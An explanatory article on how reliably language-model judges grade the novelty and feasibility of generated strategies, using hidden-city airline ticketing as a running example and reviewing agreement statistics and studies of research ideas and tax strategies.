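# How reliably language models judge the novelty and feasibility of generated strategies

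## What the judge is asked, and how its reliability is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade, compare or classify text in place of a human reader. People use LLM judges because a model can write hundreds of tax plans, business plans or ways around a regulation in the time an expert needs to read a few of them. The judge, which is sometimes the same model that wrote the strategies, usually grades them for novelty and feasibility. Novelty is roughly how far a strategy differs from what people already know. Feasibility is whether a real actor could carry it out and get the intended result.

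Most of what researchers know about such grades comes from studies of research ideas and business plans, apart from a few tests on tax and regulation. Regardless of the data, a grade can also be misread because "novel" and "feasible" each cover several questions, and a judge can answer one correctly while the reader has another in mind.

### The parts of a strategy

Here, a strategy is a proposed course of action by which a named kind of actor reaches a goal under given rules and resources. It has steps and a mechanism, which is the causal or legal reason the steps would produce the result.

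Hidden-city airline ticketing has all these parts. The actor is a passenger who wants to fly from A to B, and the goal is a cheaper trip. She finds a ticket from A to C, with a connection at B, that costs less than a ticket to B. She buys it and leaves the airport at B. The rules are the law and the airline's contract of carriage. Her resources are enough money for the ticket and a bag small enough to carry on board, since checked luggage normally travels on to C.

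GAO's *Aviation Competition* (2001), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, attributed to competition the fact that a longer trip can cost less than a nonstop flight to the city where it connects. Airlines price each pair of origin and destination separately, and the fare depends heavily on how many airlines compete for that pair. A big airline often has little nonstop competition on routes into its own hub, so those fares stay high. Travellers to a city beyond the hub can choose among several airlines, each connecting through a different hub, and this competition lowers fares. In May 2001 the nonstop fare between Chicago and Dallas was about $1,085 on the two airlines that offered it. Five other airlines sold Chicago to San Antonio through other cities for $439 to $1,108. To compete with them, one of the two Dallas carriers sold Chicago to San Antonio, with a connection in Dallas,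 for $904. A traveller bound for Dallas could save $181 by buying the ticket to San Antonio.

A strategy's steps are a poor guide to its mechanism. GAO also described back-to-back ticketing, in which a traveller avoids a $1,490 midweek fare by buying two discounted round trips at $290 each, both with a Saturday-night stay, and using half of each. As in hidden-city ticketing, she discards flights and breaks the same kind of contract. But she saves $910 because airlines use travel dates to separate business travellers from tourists, not because of competition beyond the hub. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some New Zealand citizens without quarantine vouchers booked flights that passed through New Zealand and got off there. They followed the same steps as hidden-city ticketing, but the fare was irrelevant, and the plan relied on the state being unable to refuse entry to its own citizens.

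### Three meanings of "novel"

If a model proposes hidden-city ticketing, whether the proposal is new depends on what the researcher compares it with.

She may have a list of earlier strategies, patches or publications. If the list contains back-to-back ticketing and nothing else about airlines, hidden-city ticketing is new relative to the list. It is not new to the public record, since members of Congress had drafted bills to permit it before GAO reported. It also wouldn't surprise an expert, because anyone who sets fares knows that when a ticket through the hub is cheaper than a ticket to it, passengers have a reason to get off there.

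A strategy can also be absent from the public record and still be obvious. A regulation that took effect last week may have a gap that nobody has yet described in print but that any practitioner would find in ten minutes. A strategy that uses this gap has very little value as a discovery, even though it is new to the record.

*Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a related distinction from creativity research. The philosopher Margaret Boden separated ideas new to the individual from ideas new to humanity. An LLM judge that receives only the strategy, with no list and no search tool, can assess something close to novelty for the individual, in this case the judge itself, because its grade depends on what its training data contained and what it can recall.

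The most checkable definition of novelty is a difference in mechanism from the known cases, and the discussion below assumes this definition unless a study uses another. Its weakness is that almost any strategy counts as novel when the list of known cases is short.

### Four questions inside "feasible"

A strategy is feasible if a real actor with plausible resources could carry it out and obtain the result. This definition combines four separate questions, each with a different answer for hidden-city ticketing.

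*Can the actor take the steps?* A passenger can take them on a one-way trip with hand luggage. It is doubtful that she can on a round trip, because airlines usually cancel the remaining flights once a passenger misses one. GAO's Dallas fares were for a trip out on 31 May and back on 1 June, so a passenger who got off at Dallas on the way out could have lost her flight home and her $181.

*Do the rules allow them?* Skiplagging is not illegal but violates airline ticket contracts, according to AVweb's *Airlines Push Back On ‘Skiplagging’ Ticket-Buying Strategy*. American Airlines' conditions of carriage, which the consultancy Fideres quotes in *Skipping the Flight Fantastic*, prohibit "purchasing a ticket without intending to fly all flights to gain lower fares". A passenger therefore breaches this term only if she intends to skip a flight when she buys the ticket, not if she changes her mind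 halfway. Airlines struggle to prove that intention, as Aviation A2Z's *Lufthansa faces legal defeat after court rejects e414 penalty* (2025) noted after a German ruling against Lufthansa. Accounts of that ruling differ on how far it protects passengers who planned from the start to skip a flight.

*Does the actor have the means?* She needs money for the fare and a route where the price gap exists, which is harder to come by. GAO found such gaps in 16 percent of the business markets it examined and 1 percent of the leisure markets, though the sample was not random. Search sites have since made the gaps easier to find. The travel news outlet Skift reports that hidden-city tickets make up about 30 percent of the flights booked on one such site, Skiplagged. Other actors face different costs. Airlines have demanded compensation from travel agents who sold these tickets. Skiplagged lost $9.4 million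 to American Airlines, but the judgment was for the use of copyrighted material, and the judge declined to revive the contract claims (Keckley, 2025, *Judge Affirms $9.4M Verdict For American Airlines In IP Case*).

The result usually follows for one passenger on one trip, but a passenger who does it habitually risks losing her frequent-flyer miles or being permanently banned. The saving might also disappear if everybody could do it openly. Airlines and industry experts told GAO that a law permitting the practice could immediately raise fares to destinations beyond the hub.

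One judge could reasonably grade the strategy infeasible because the contract forbids it, while another could reasonably grade it feasible because people do it every day. They agree on all the facts but interpret feasibility differently. Under the definition above, a strategy that breaches a contract is feasible only if the actor can bear the consequences of the breach. A researcher who wants only compliant strategies has to say so in the instructions.

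Other studies define feasibility differently. In *SFBench*, a test of 197 claims in materials science, Costello, Mayfield and colleagues (2026) call a claim feasible if a sufficiently skilled team could achieve it with appropriate resources and current science and technology. This definition assumes that the resources are available and takes little account of rules, which is reasonable for a superconductor but much too generous for a tax plan. A high score on scientific feasibility is therefore weak evidence that a judge understands what a small firm can afford. Two other features of the design apply well to strategies. Every assessment is dated, because new technology can make an infeasible claim feasible, just as a new court ruling can make a strategy feasible. The design also accepts one sound reason as enough to show that a claim is infeasible, but requires a case for feasibility to cover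 every crucial aspect.

For example, if a strategy has a 90 percent chance of passing each of the four questions, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent. A judge that finds each part likely and then grades the whole as very likely has made a mistake, even though each step looked fine.

### Judging formats and rubrics

In pointwise judging, a judge grades each proposal on its own. Ruan and colleagues use this method, drawing judges from a panel of ten language models. Each judge gives an idea numerical scores for originality, feasibility and clarity. Grading a hundred strategies takes a hundred calls per judge. But each judge uses its own scale, because the format doesn't define what a 7 means.

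In pairwise judging, the model sees two proposals and picks the better one, so it no longer needs a rating scale. The result is a ranking, which cannot show that every strategy in the batch is useless. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, reaching 4,950 pairs for a hundred strategies.

A matching judge answers a narrower question, whether a generated strategy has the same mechanism as a particular known case. For example, "Fly to San Antonio through Dallas and get off" matches hidden-city ticketing however it is worded, while back-to-back ticketing does not. Experts can settle most such questions by pointing at the mechanism, so a matching judge is much easier to check than one that makes an open judgement, which means grading a strategy without a correct answer or known case to compare it with. However, matching only tests novelty against the list of known cases, and small errors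 accumulate. If a judge wrongly reports a match in 2 percent of comparisons and its errors are independent, it will wrongly reject about 45 percent of truly new strategies when it compares each one with 30 known cases.

A rubric is the part of the judge's instructions that states what to grade and what each grade means. SFBench's rubric has five levels, from −2 ("extremely unlikely to be feasible") to +2, and ties the two ends to 95 percent confidence. If a claim leaves something out, the judge is told to score each plausible reading and combine the scores according to how likely each reading is. This rule can mislead when the claim is a strategy. If a plan doesn't say who will carry it out, and it is clearly feasible for a passenger but clearly infeasible for a travel agent, the combined score may be 0. The rubric defines 0 as no strong argument for or against, but here there is a strong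 argument for one reading and a strong argument against the other. Naming the actor in the prompt is a simpler solution than any refinement of the scale.

### The expert panel as the human standard

Measuring a judge's reliability requires something to compare it with, and for novelty this is usually a panel of experts. The practice comes from creativity research, where the psychologist Teresa Amabile published the Consensual Assessment Technique in 1982. In the standard form that Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues describe in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, experts rate the products independently and without specific scoring criteria. They draw on their own sense of the field, and their consensus serves as the measure.

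This technique is close to the opposite of a rubric, because it relies on standards that experts have absorbed but cannot fully write down. Laverghetta and colleagues say it predicts real creative achievement in several domains. It suits poems and product designs. For strategies, it seems better suited to judging novelty than feasibility, because feasibility may depend on a legal question with a correct answer that the panel can get wrong. The panel's overall score also doesn't show how a response rates on each component of originality, which researchers have split into uncommonness (few people give this response), remoteness (it is far from everyday ideas) and cleverness. Uncommonness resembles absence from the record, while cleverness is closer to not being obvious to an expert.

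Experts also disagree with each other, sometimes a lot, so the fair comparison for a judge is the human baseline, which is how much experts agree with each other on the same items.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which judge and experts give the same verdict. It can flatter a judge badly. In this invented example, experts and an LLM judge classify 100 strategies:

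| | Judge: feasible | Judge: not feasible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: feasible | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Experts: not feasible | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The judge approved every strategy, so it agreed with the experts on the 90 percent they approved but identified none of the bad ones.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement that the two raters' overall yes and no rates would produce by chance. Then

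κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is 0.90. The experts say yes 90 percent of the time and the judge says yes every time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.90 × 1.00 = 0.90 for yes and 0.10 × 0 = 0 for no. These sum to a p_e of 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

A second judge catches 8 of the 10 infeasible strategies but also rejects 8 of the 90 good ones, so it too agrees with the experts on 90 of 100. Its yes rate is 84 percent, so p_e is 0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.772, and kappa is about 0.56. The two judges have the same percent agreement, although their results would be very different for someone screening strategies.

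Kappa also depends on the mix of items. If experts had found 50 of the 100 strategies feasible and a judge had made five errors in each direction, agreement would again be 90 percent, but kappa would be 0.80. Costello and colleagues warn that kappa can behave counterintuitively when the grades are highly skewed, and they chose their claims to spread roughly evenly over the five levels. Generated strategies will not be spread so evenly, so a kappa from a balanced test does not transfer directly to a batch in which only one strategy in twenty is good.

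For scales with more than two grades, a weighted version penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Costello and colleagues use quadratic weights, which set the penalty to the square of the distance between the two grades, so confusing +2 with +1 has a penalty of 1 and confusing +2 with −2 has a penalty of 16. Agreement between two experts on this measure was 0.56 on a first reading of the claims and 0.74 after the writers had revised the unclear ones.

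### Order, level and the intraclass correlation

Many studies report rank correlation instead. Spearman's rho compares the order in which two raters put the items and ignores the scales they use. It runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). Take five invented strategies, graded for feasibility out of 10, with a pass mark of 6:

| Strategy | Experts | Judge | Experts' verdict | Judge's verdict |
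|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | fail | fail |
| B | 4 | 6 | fail | pass |
| C | 5 | 7 | fail | pass |
| D | 6 | 8 | pass | pass |
| E | 7 | 9 | pass | pass |

The judge grades every strategy two points higher than the experts do. The order is the same, so rho is exactly 1, but the judge passes B and C, which the experts reject. Leniency is the tendency to grade higher than experts do, or to say yes more often, and rank correlation cannot detect it when it is uniform. It makes no difference to someone who takes the best two strategies, since both columns give D and E, but someone who builds everything the judge passes spends half the effort on strategies the experts reject.

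The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the strategies, rather than from noise or from some raters being stricter than others. When the ICC is near 1, it matters little who did the rating. There are two main versions, and papers do not always make clear which one they report. The consistency version leaves out constant differences in strictness, so the lenient judge above scores a perfect 1. The absolute-agreement version counts them and gives about 0.56 on the same ten grades. The ICC also falls when the strategies resemble one another, because there is less real difference to find. The same judge may therefore have a high ICC on a batch that mixes brilliant plans with nonsense and a low one on a shortlist of plausible plans.

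### Repeating an answer and getting it right

Researchers often run a judge several times and report how stable its grades are. This repeatability matters because a judge that grades the same strategy 3 on one run and 8 on the next is not useful. But the judge that said yes to all 100 strategies would say yes to all of them again, so its repeatability is perfect even though its kappa is 0.

Costello and colleagues measured both properties in three OpenAI models, all since superseded. They ran each model three times over the materials claims and computed Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. Alpha was 0.91 for o1, 0.81 for o3 and 0.90 for GPT-5. Although o1 was slightly more consistent than GPT-5, it agreed least with the experts' scores. Agreement with the experts rose with each newer model, o3 and then GPT-5, but stayed below the experts' agreement with one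 another.

Validity, whether the grade measures what it claims to measure, has layers too. Laverghetta and colleagues had people and models rate students' solutions to design problems such as traffic congestion, and compared the ratings with earlier scores from raters trained in engineering. The ratings from 72 people with science or engineering degrees correlated with those scores at 0.44 without example solutions and 0.47 with them. Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, did better: 0.60 and 0.67 without examples, 0.74 and 0.76 with them. (The 72 came from an online recruitment platform, so this is not quite a victory over specialists.)

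The models predicted the panel's score but largely failed to separate the facets that the score is supposed to combine. In people's ratings, cleverness, remoteness and uncommonness correlated with one another and with originality at no more than 0.67. In the models' ratings, some facets correlated with originality at up to 0.99 once the models had seen examples. Laverghetta and colleagues describe this as stronger predictive validity with weaker construct validity. A judge like that could correlate well with the panel's scores and still be unable to tell a strategy that is merely rare from one that an expert would have missed.

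## How far experts agree with one another

A correlation of 0.6 between an LLM judge and a panel of experts may be good or poor, depending on how closely experts agree with one another. The evidence on that agreement comes from scientists who rated research ideas rather than strategies.

### Six experts and 22 ideas

Ruan and colleagues' benchmark, LiveIdeaBench, ranks language models by the research ideas they write from a single keyword, and LLM judges give all the scores. To check the judges, the researchers recruited six experts in partial differential equations. The researchers took two ideas from each of 11 models spaced evenly down the ranking, most of them about 100 words long. The experts read the 22 ideas in random order, without knowing which model wrote each one, and graded originality, feasibility and clarity from 1 to 10, as the LLM judges did.

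The intraclass correlation of the six experts' averaged grades was 0.823 for originality, 0.782 for clarity and 0.453 for feasibility. Ruan and colleagues call the feasibility figure poor. They describe all three as measures of absolute agreement, but I can reproduce them from the published individual ratings only by using the consistency version. Absolute agreement is lower, at about 0.77 for originality and 0.40 for feasibility, because the experts differed in strictness. One expert's originality grades averaged 3.9 and another's averaged 6.2.

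Even the feasibility ICC of 0.453 depends heavily on one idea, a "quantum-inspired" neural network that none of the six experts graded above 5 for feasibility. Without that idea, the ICC falls to about 0.08, so the experts agreed that it was unlikely to work but agreed on very little else. The ICC without it is low partly because most of the other ideas propose using machine learning to solve equations faster, and any ICC is lower when the ideas being graded are similar.

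The set also happens to test the experts' consistency, because one small model, nova-lite-v1, wrote almost the same idea twice. Both versions use a neural network to predict where a numerical solver needs a finer grid, and their first two sentences are identical. The experts' average originality grade was 4.7 for one version and 6.3 for the other. One expert graded them 3 and 7, and another graded their clarity 1 and 7. The LLM judges gave the two versions nearly equal originality grades, 7.4 and 7.3, as a reader who noticed the duplication would.

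### What one expert's grade is worth

People who use an LLM judge often have only one expert to check it against, who may be the researcher herself, and few have six. The Spearman-Brown formula converts the reliability of a panel's average rating into the reliability of one member's ratings.

The idea is to split each grade into a part that all the experts share and a private part that varies from expert to expert. When k experts' grades are averaged, the shared part stays as it was, while the variance of the private part shrinks to 1/k of its size. Write r for the reliability of one expert, meaning the proportion of the variation in her grades that comes from the shared part. The reliability R of the average is then

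R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

and solving for r gives

r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

For originality, r is 0.823 / (6 − 5 × 0.823), or about 0.44. For feasibility, it is 0.453 / (6 − 5 × 0.453), or about 0.12. This means that only about an eighth of the variation in one expert's feasibility grades reflects judgments shared with the other experts, and that the feasibility grades of two randomly chosen experts should have a correlation of about 0.12. It would take about 34 experts to make the average feasibility grade as reliable as the average originality grade is with six.

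The formula assumes that the part of each rating particular to one panel member is independent of the others. If several members trained in the same laboratory and picked up the same prejudices there, the formula counts those prejudices as reliability and overstates how reliable the panel is.

### The ceiling on a judge's correlation

A perfect judge, whose grades captured exactly what the experts' grades have in common, would still have a correlation below 1 with the panel's average, because the average retains some of what is particular to each expert. The expected correlation is the square root of the panel's reliability, so it is √0.823, or about 0.91, for originality and √0.453, or about 0.67, for feasibility.

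Ruan and colleagues plot the correlations between the experts' average ratings and the LLM judges' average ratings. The correlations calculated from their published ratings are about 0.82 for originality, 0.57 for feasibility and 0.42 for clarity. The table compares these with the ceiling and with the correlation expected from a seventh expert like the first six.

| | Reliability of six experts | Reliability of one expert | Ceiling for a judge | Expected from a seventh expert | LLM judges |
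|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Feasibility | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Clarity | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The LLM judges' score of 0.57 on feasibility is about 85 percent of what a perfect judge could expect and more than twice what another expert would get, although it looks mediocre on its own. The LLM judges did worst on clarity. The experts agreed fairly well about it, and a seventh expert would probably have predicted their average better than the LLM judges did.

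These comparisons are very uncertain. With 22 ideas, the 95 percent confidence interval for the feasibility correlation runs from about 0.20 to 0.80. Leaving out the quantum-inspired idea lowers the correlation from 0.57 to about 0.29.

The comparison with a seventh expert also favors the models, because it matches one person against the average of a panel of LLM judges. For this check, Ruan and colleagues averaged the scores of every eligible judge in their panel of ten. The benchmark uses only three judges, drawn at random for each idea, so its ordinary scores are noisier than the ones they validated.

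Correlation also doesn't show whether one group grades higher than the other. Although prompted to be extremely demanding reviewers, the judges gave an average of 7.2 for originality, compared with the experts' 5.1. Their averages for individual ideas ranged only from 6.2 to 8.2, while the experts' ranged from 2.8 to 7.0. A researcher who kept every idea that scored 6 or more for originality would keep all 22 using the judges' grades, but nine using the experts'.

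### Longer proposals

Ruan and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the short descriptions, which gave experts only a hundred words on which to judge feasibility. But experts also agreed little in a 2024 experiment that gave them far more to read. Researchers in natural language processing wrote 49 research proposals averaging about 900 words, and an AI system wrote others averaging nearly 1,200. Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews, spending about half an hour on each.

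To measure consistency, the experimenters randomly split each proposal's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the proposals, then checked how often the other half's scores agreed with that sorting. They agreed 56.1 percent of the time, averaged over 20 random splits, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On the same measure, agreement was 66.0 percent in a 2021 consistency experiment at the NeurIPS conference and 71.9 percent on about 1,200 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2024. Conference reviewers see a finished paper with results, which probably explains most of the gap.

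Reviewers complained that AI-written proposals, despite their length, left out how a step would work or chose datasets that didn't fit the question. One said an idea was too vague to assess. A generated strategy can easily have the same fault if it describes its advantages at length but omits practical details, such as who signs which form.

The experimenters put LLM evaluators through nearly the same test:

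| Evaluator | Agreement with reviewers |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, comparing pairs | 53.3% |
| Claude 3.5, grading directly | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o, grading directly | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, comparing pairs | 45.0% |
| Reviewer from the AI Scientist, an automated research system | 43.3% |

The safer conclusion from these results is that neither the experts nor the language models judged ideas much better than chance. Even in 2024 the results were weak evidence that models judge ideas worse than experts do, although people have often read them that way, and newer models have since replaced all the ones tested. The top and bottom quarters held at most about 74 proposals, so the gap between the best evaluator and the reviewers amounts to about two proposals. The comparison slightly favoured the models, because they had to match the average of all the reviewers, while each half of the reviewers had to match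 only the other half, which is a noisier target.

The reviews also show how little an overall grade reveals about feasibility. Reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.73 with their novelty scores and at only 0.10 with their feasibility scores. A judge could learn to predict the overall score very well while learning almost nothing about whether anyone could carry out the proposal. (Researchers later did carry out some of these proposals, which makes a better test possible.)

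### The same scientist three weeks later

Experts also disagree with their own earlier grades. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven ideas in each of two rounds, usually about three weeks apart. Each idea received an overall grade from 0 to 10 and grades on eight narrower scales, which made 7,938 ratings. Six of the seven ideas came from an AI system. The seventh was a control, adapted from a published paper in the researcher's field and written in the same format as the others. This idea was identical in both rounds, but the researchers did not know that one would be repeated.

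The control's overall grade rose an average of 0.44 points, but the 95 percent confidence interval, from −0.12 to 1.01, includes zero, so the drift named in the paper's title could be chance. The rise varied between 0.31 and 0.48 points depending on how Zhang and colleagues treated outliers, and it was statistically significant under only some of the methods. In a side experiment, 24 researchers rated all seven ideas again without any changes, and their grades rose by only 0.13 points, which is also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

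The evidence that individual grades are unstable is much stronger. The intraclass correlation between a researcher's first and second overall grades for the control was 0.586. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a researcher's grade would have to change by about 4.4 points, almost half the scale, to show with confidence that their opinion had changed. Weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.60 for originality, 0.52 for ease of implementation, and 0.28 for clarity. These figures may overstate how reliable the grades are. The researchers rated control ideas from different fields, so someone who always grades generously or always grades strictly would look consistent even if they couldn't tell a good idea from a bad one.

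Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues aligned an LLM evaluator to the first set of human grades. They fitted a linear correction to each of its eight narrower scores, then used regression to find the weights that best predicted the researchers' overall grades. On ideas held out from the fitting, the prediction error was 1.86, compared with 15.35 when all eight scores had equal weight. They then used the aligned evaluator to choose six ideas for each researcher's second round from the same pool of 100 candidates.

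Its choices scored 0.29 points higher than the first round's, but the unchanged control's score rose by more than that. After Zhang and colleagues subtracted each researcher's change on the control, the difference was −0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

The conclusion that the gains from alignment were transient goes further than the data support. The interval includes both the full 0.29 gain and a substantial loss. The correction relies on each researcher's grade of one idea, and the study itself shows that such grades are unstable. On average, nearly three of the six ideas were the same in both rounds, which left the evaluator little room to produce a gain. Among the ideas that appeared in only one round, the gain was 0.57 points before the correction and 0.12 after it. Still, only the control showed that the apparent gain was no larger than a change in how the researchers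 were grading.

### Noise or different standards

Experts may disagree because each one's ratings contain random error, which can be reduced by averaging the ratings of more experts. If so, a judge is as good as a human if it predicts the panel's average at least as well as one more expert would. The LLM judges in Ruan and colleagues' study meet that standard for originality and feasibility, but not for clarity. However, the standard for feasibility is a correlation of only 0.23, so meeting it is no reason to trust the judge with a decision. The duplicated idea and the unstable grades at Duke both support the random-error explanation, because differences in experts' standards cannot explain why one person gives the same idea different grades.

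The other reading is that experts apply different standards, each fairly consistently. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this view. They estimated how much weight the researchers gave each of the eight scales in their overall grades, and found no significant change between rounds. This is weak support, since a study of this size could easily miss a moderate change, and the weights for the whole group could stay stable even if individual members changed theirs.

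The six experts in the equations study differed in how their originality grades related to their feasibility grades. One tended to rate more original ideas as less feasible, with a correlation of about −0.44. For another the correlation was about +0.62, and for the remaining four it lay between −0.32 and 0.04. The gap between the two extremes is larger than chance would normally produce with 22 ideas. The first expert may regard familiar methods as more feasible, while the other may reward a well-developed idea on both scales. An average of their feasibility grades would then reflect neither expert's standard.

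If experts apply different standards, a claim that a model judges as well as a human should specify which human. A model could match a panel's average rating and still poorly predict what any one expert would approve, so some researchers fit judges to individual people instead. For strategies, asking narrower questions often helps more. Suppose one tax lawyer calls a plan feasible because the statute permits it, and another calls it infeasible because the client couldn't afford the audit. Averaging their ratings hides both reasons, while separate grades for legality and cost would preserve them. Some disagreement also comes from unclear writing rather than from the experts. In Costello and colleagues' test, agreement rose after the writers revised the unclear claims.

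A model judge can agree with experts more closely than they agree with one another and still mislead. The researchers who ran the 2024 experiment warned that replacing reviewers with a model may reduce variance but add bias, because the model's grades are more consistent but may depend on superficial features. If one expert on a panel overrates strategies that mention "quantum", the grades of five colleagues reduce the effect. A model with the same bias applies it to every strategy, so averaging its grades over a hundred runs will not remove it.

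## Tests on generated strategies in tax and regulation

The evidence covered so far comes from research ideas. Two other studies tested models on strategies, one on plans to pay less US tax and the other on ways to profit from gaps in regulations. In the tax study, models graded well when they could compare an answer with a known strategy, but poorly when they had to decide for themselves whether a strategy would work. The regulation study relies on both kinds of grading but reports a comparison with human verdicts for only one.

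### Telling working tax strategies from broken ones

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) tested models on 36 known strategies for reducing US tax. Tax law experts worked out the details from public sources, which are often deliberately vague. Each write-up gives the taxpayer's background and goals, the applicable legal authorities, the steps, and an analysis of why they succeed. The project grew out of Shelter Check, a 2022 proposal to have AI find tax-minimization strategies by reading the law.

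The experts also wrote a second version of each strategy, changing a step so that the plan would unambiguously fail. A judge that understands the mechanism should accept the original and reject the altered version. The table shows the results for three models that had to say whether each strategy was "viable" without seeing the experts' analysis. The last two columns are calculated from the counts.

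| | Working strategies called viable | Broken strategies called viable | Agreement with experts | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 82% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 | 78% | 0.56 |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 71% | 0.42 |

Nearly all the errors are approvals of broken strategies, so these models' rejections are more reliable than their approvals. Of o3's 25 rejections, 24 were correct, as were 35 of its 47 approvals. Claude 4 was correct in 16 of its 17 rejections, but more than a third of the strategies it approved were broken.

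The researchers also asked whether each strategy was "correct", which is a stricter standard than "viable". A lawyer might call a plan viable if there is a respectable argument for it, but correct only if it works as described. The models accepted none of the 36 broken strategies as correct, but this result was guaranteed because the experts had revised the altered steps until the models rejected them.

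The counts for "viable" are a better test, although probably an easy one, because the models had already rejected all of these broken strategies when the prompt used "correct". When it used "viable" instead, o3 approved a third of them and Claude 4 more than half. A plan that unambiguously fails is neither correct nor viable, so the stricter standard of "correct" can't explain the difference. The word "viable" seems to have led the models to give plans the benefit of the doubt, and asking whether a strategy "could work" would probably have the same effect.

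When given the experts' legal analysis, o3 and Claude 4 were more likely to rate a strategy as viable, but Gemini 2.5 was not. A judge should take sound analysis into account. But the analysis that comes with a generated strategy is usually written by the same model, and it will present the plan as workable whether or not it is.

### Grading one step and grading a whole strategy

In another task, Blair-Stanek and colleagues removed one step from a strategy and asked a model to supply it. They used 144 steps from 34 of the strategies and kept the other two strategies as examples for the prompt. An answer scored 3 if it meant the same as the missing step, 2 if it left out or added an important detail, 1 if it differed fundamentally, and 0 if it had nothing in common with the missing step.

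To test whether a model could do this grading, the researchers had a human expert and o1, an earlier OpenAI model, grade the same answers from Claude 3.5. The rank correlation between their grades was 0.89. The researchers then used o3 to grade all the final results, so the model they tested was closely related to the final grader but not the same.

This task is a form of matching. The grader sees the original step and judges how close the answer comes to it, so it needs only enough tax law to understand both. The grade is also a poor measure of whether the answer would work, because the prompt asked for a step that would meet the goals, and a step that met them in a different way would still have scored 1. At best, the models scored 3 on slightly over half the steps, and some of the other answers may have been good tax planning.

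The researchers then gave o1-preview and Claude 3.5 only the authorities, the background and the goals, and asked for a complete strategy. This produced 72 strategies, 36 from each model. Most of them differed from the one in the dataset, so there was no answer to compare them with, and tax experts had to do legal research on each. Their scale again ran from 0 to 3:

- 3 if the strategy works legally on the authorities given, meets the goals and respects basic economic and commercial reality
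- 2 if it needs a minor change or overlooks a legal or economic issue
- 1 if it needs substantial changes, or if it deserves a 2 but makes no use of one of the authorities
- 0 if even substantial changes could not save it

The top grade covers most of what makes a strategy feasible. The grade of 1 also reflects whether the strategy followed the prompt, because a strategy can lose a point for ignoring an authority it didn't need. Ignoring that authority doesn't affect whether a taxpayer could use the plan.

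The experts gave full marks to 11 of o1-preview's strategies and 7 of Claude 3.5's. The average grades were closer, at 1.47 and 1.23, because most of o1-preview's strategies got either a 0 or a 3.

Finally, o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 graded a subset of these strategies using the experts' rubric.

| What the model graded | What it had to go on | Grader | Rank correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
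| One step | The original step and a rubric | o1 | 0.89 |
| A whole strategy | A rubric | o3 | 0.48 |
| A whole strategy | A rubric | Gemini 2.5 | 0.48 |
| A whole strategy | A rubric | Claude 4 | 0.30 |

Claude 4 never gave a 0 and graded half of the strategies higher than the experts did. It is therefore of little use for screening o1-preview's output, where the main task is to identify worthless strategies.

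The ranking of the three graders is uncertain. Even if they had graded all 72 strategies, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.28 to 0.64 for a correlation of 0.48, and from about 0.07 to 0.50 for a correlation of 0.30.

The drop from 0.89 is too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear. Blair-Stanek and colleagues suggest that a whole strategy is more complex to grade than a single step. The lack of a known answer may matter just as much, and their design changes both at once. A further test could separate the two by giving the judge a known strategy to compare each whole plan with, or by asking it to grade single steps without showing the originals.

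Disagreement among tax experts could also account for part of the drop. The researchers acknowledge that the grading required debatable legal judgments. If two tax experts' grades had a correlation of only 0.5, the maximum correlation between a judge's grades and either expert's would be about 0.71. A score of 0.48 would then be about two thirds of that maximum. Experts can agree much more easily on whether two steps are the same, so the maximum for the matching task was probably close to 1.

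The leniency matters more in a generated batch than it did in the test with altered steps, where half of the strategies worked. Only 18 of the 72 generated strategies earned full marks. Suppose a judge with o3's error rates from the earlier test had screened them. It would have approved about 17 or 18 of the 18 good strategies and a third of the other 54, which is another 18. Half of the strategies it approved would have fallen short. This is only an illustration, since generated strategies may fail in more obvious ways, or in subtler ones, than strategies that experts have deliberately broken. (With enough expert labels, a researcher can estimate such false approvals and correct for them.)

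All the models in this study date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have committed to running new models through all the tests and publishing the results. The gap between matching and open judgement may well have narrowed, so 0.48 is a poor estimate of how a current model would perform.

### How experts checked the apparently novel strategy

One of the strategies that earned full marks looked new to the experts. Its prompt contained the authorities, background and goals of a known strategy that combined a type of pooled bank fund with offsetting financial bets. The plan from o1-preview used the same components but got around a limit on deducting losses by using the fund's accounting periods, which no known strategy had done. Because of this different mechanism, the plan counts as novel on the definition used here.

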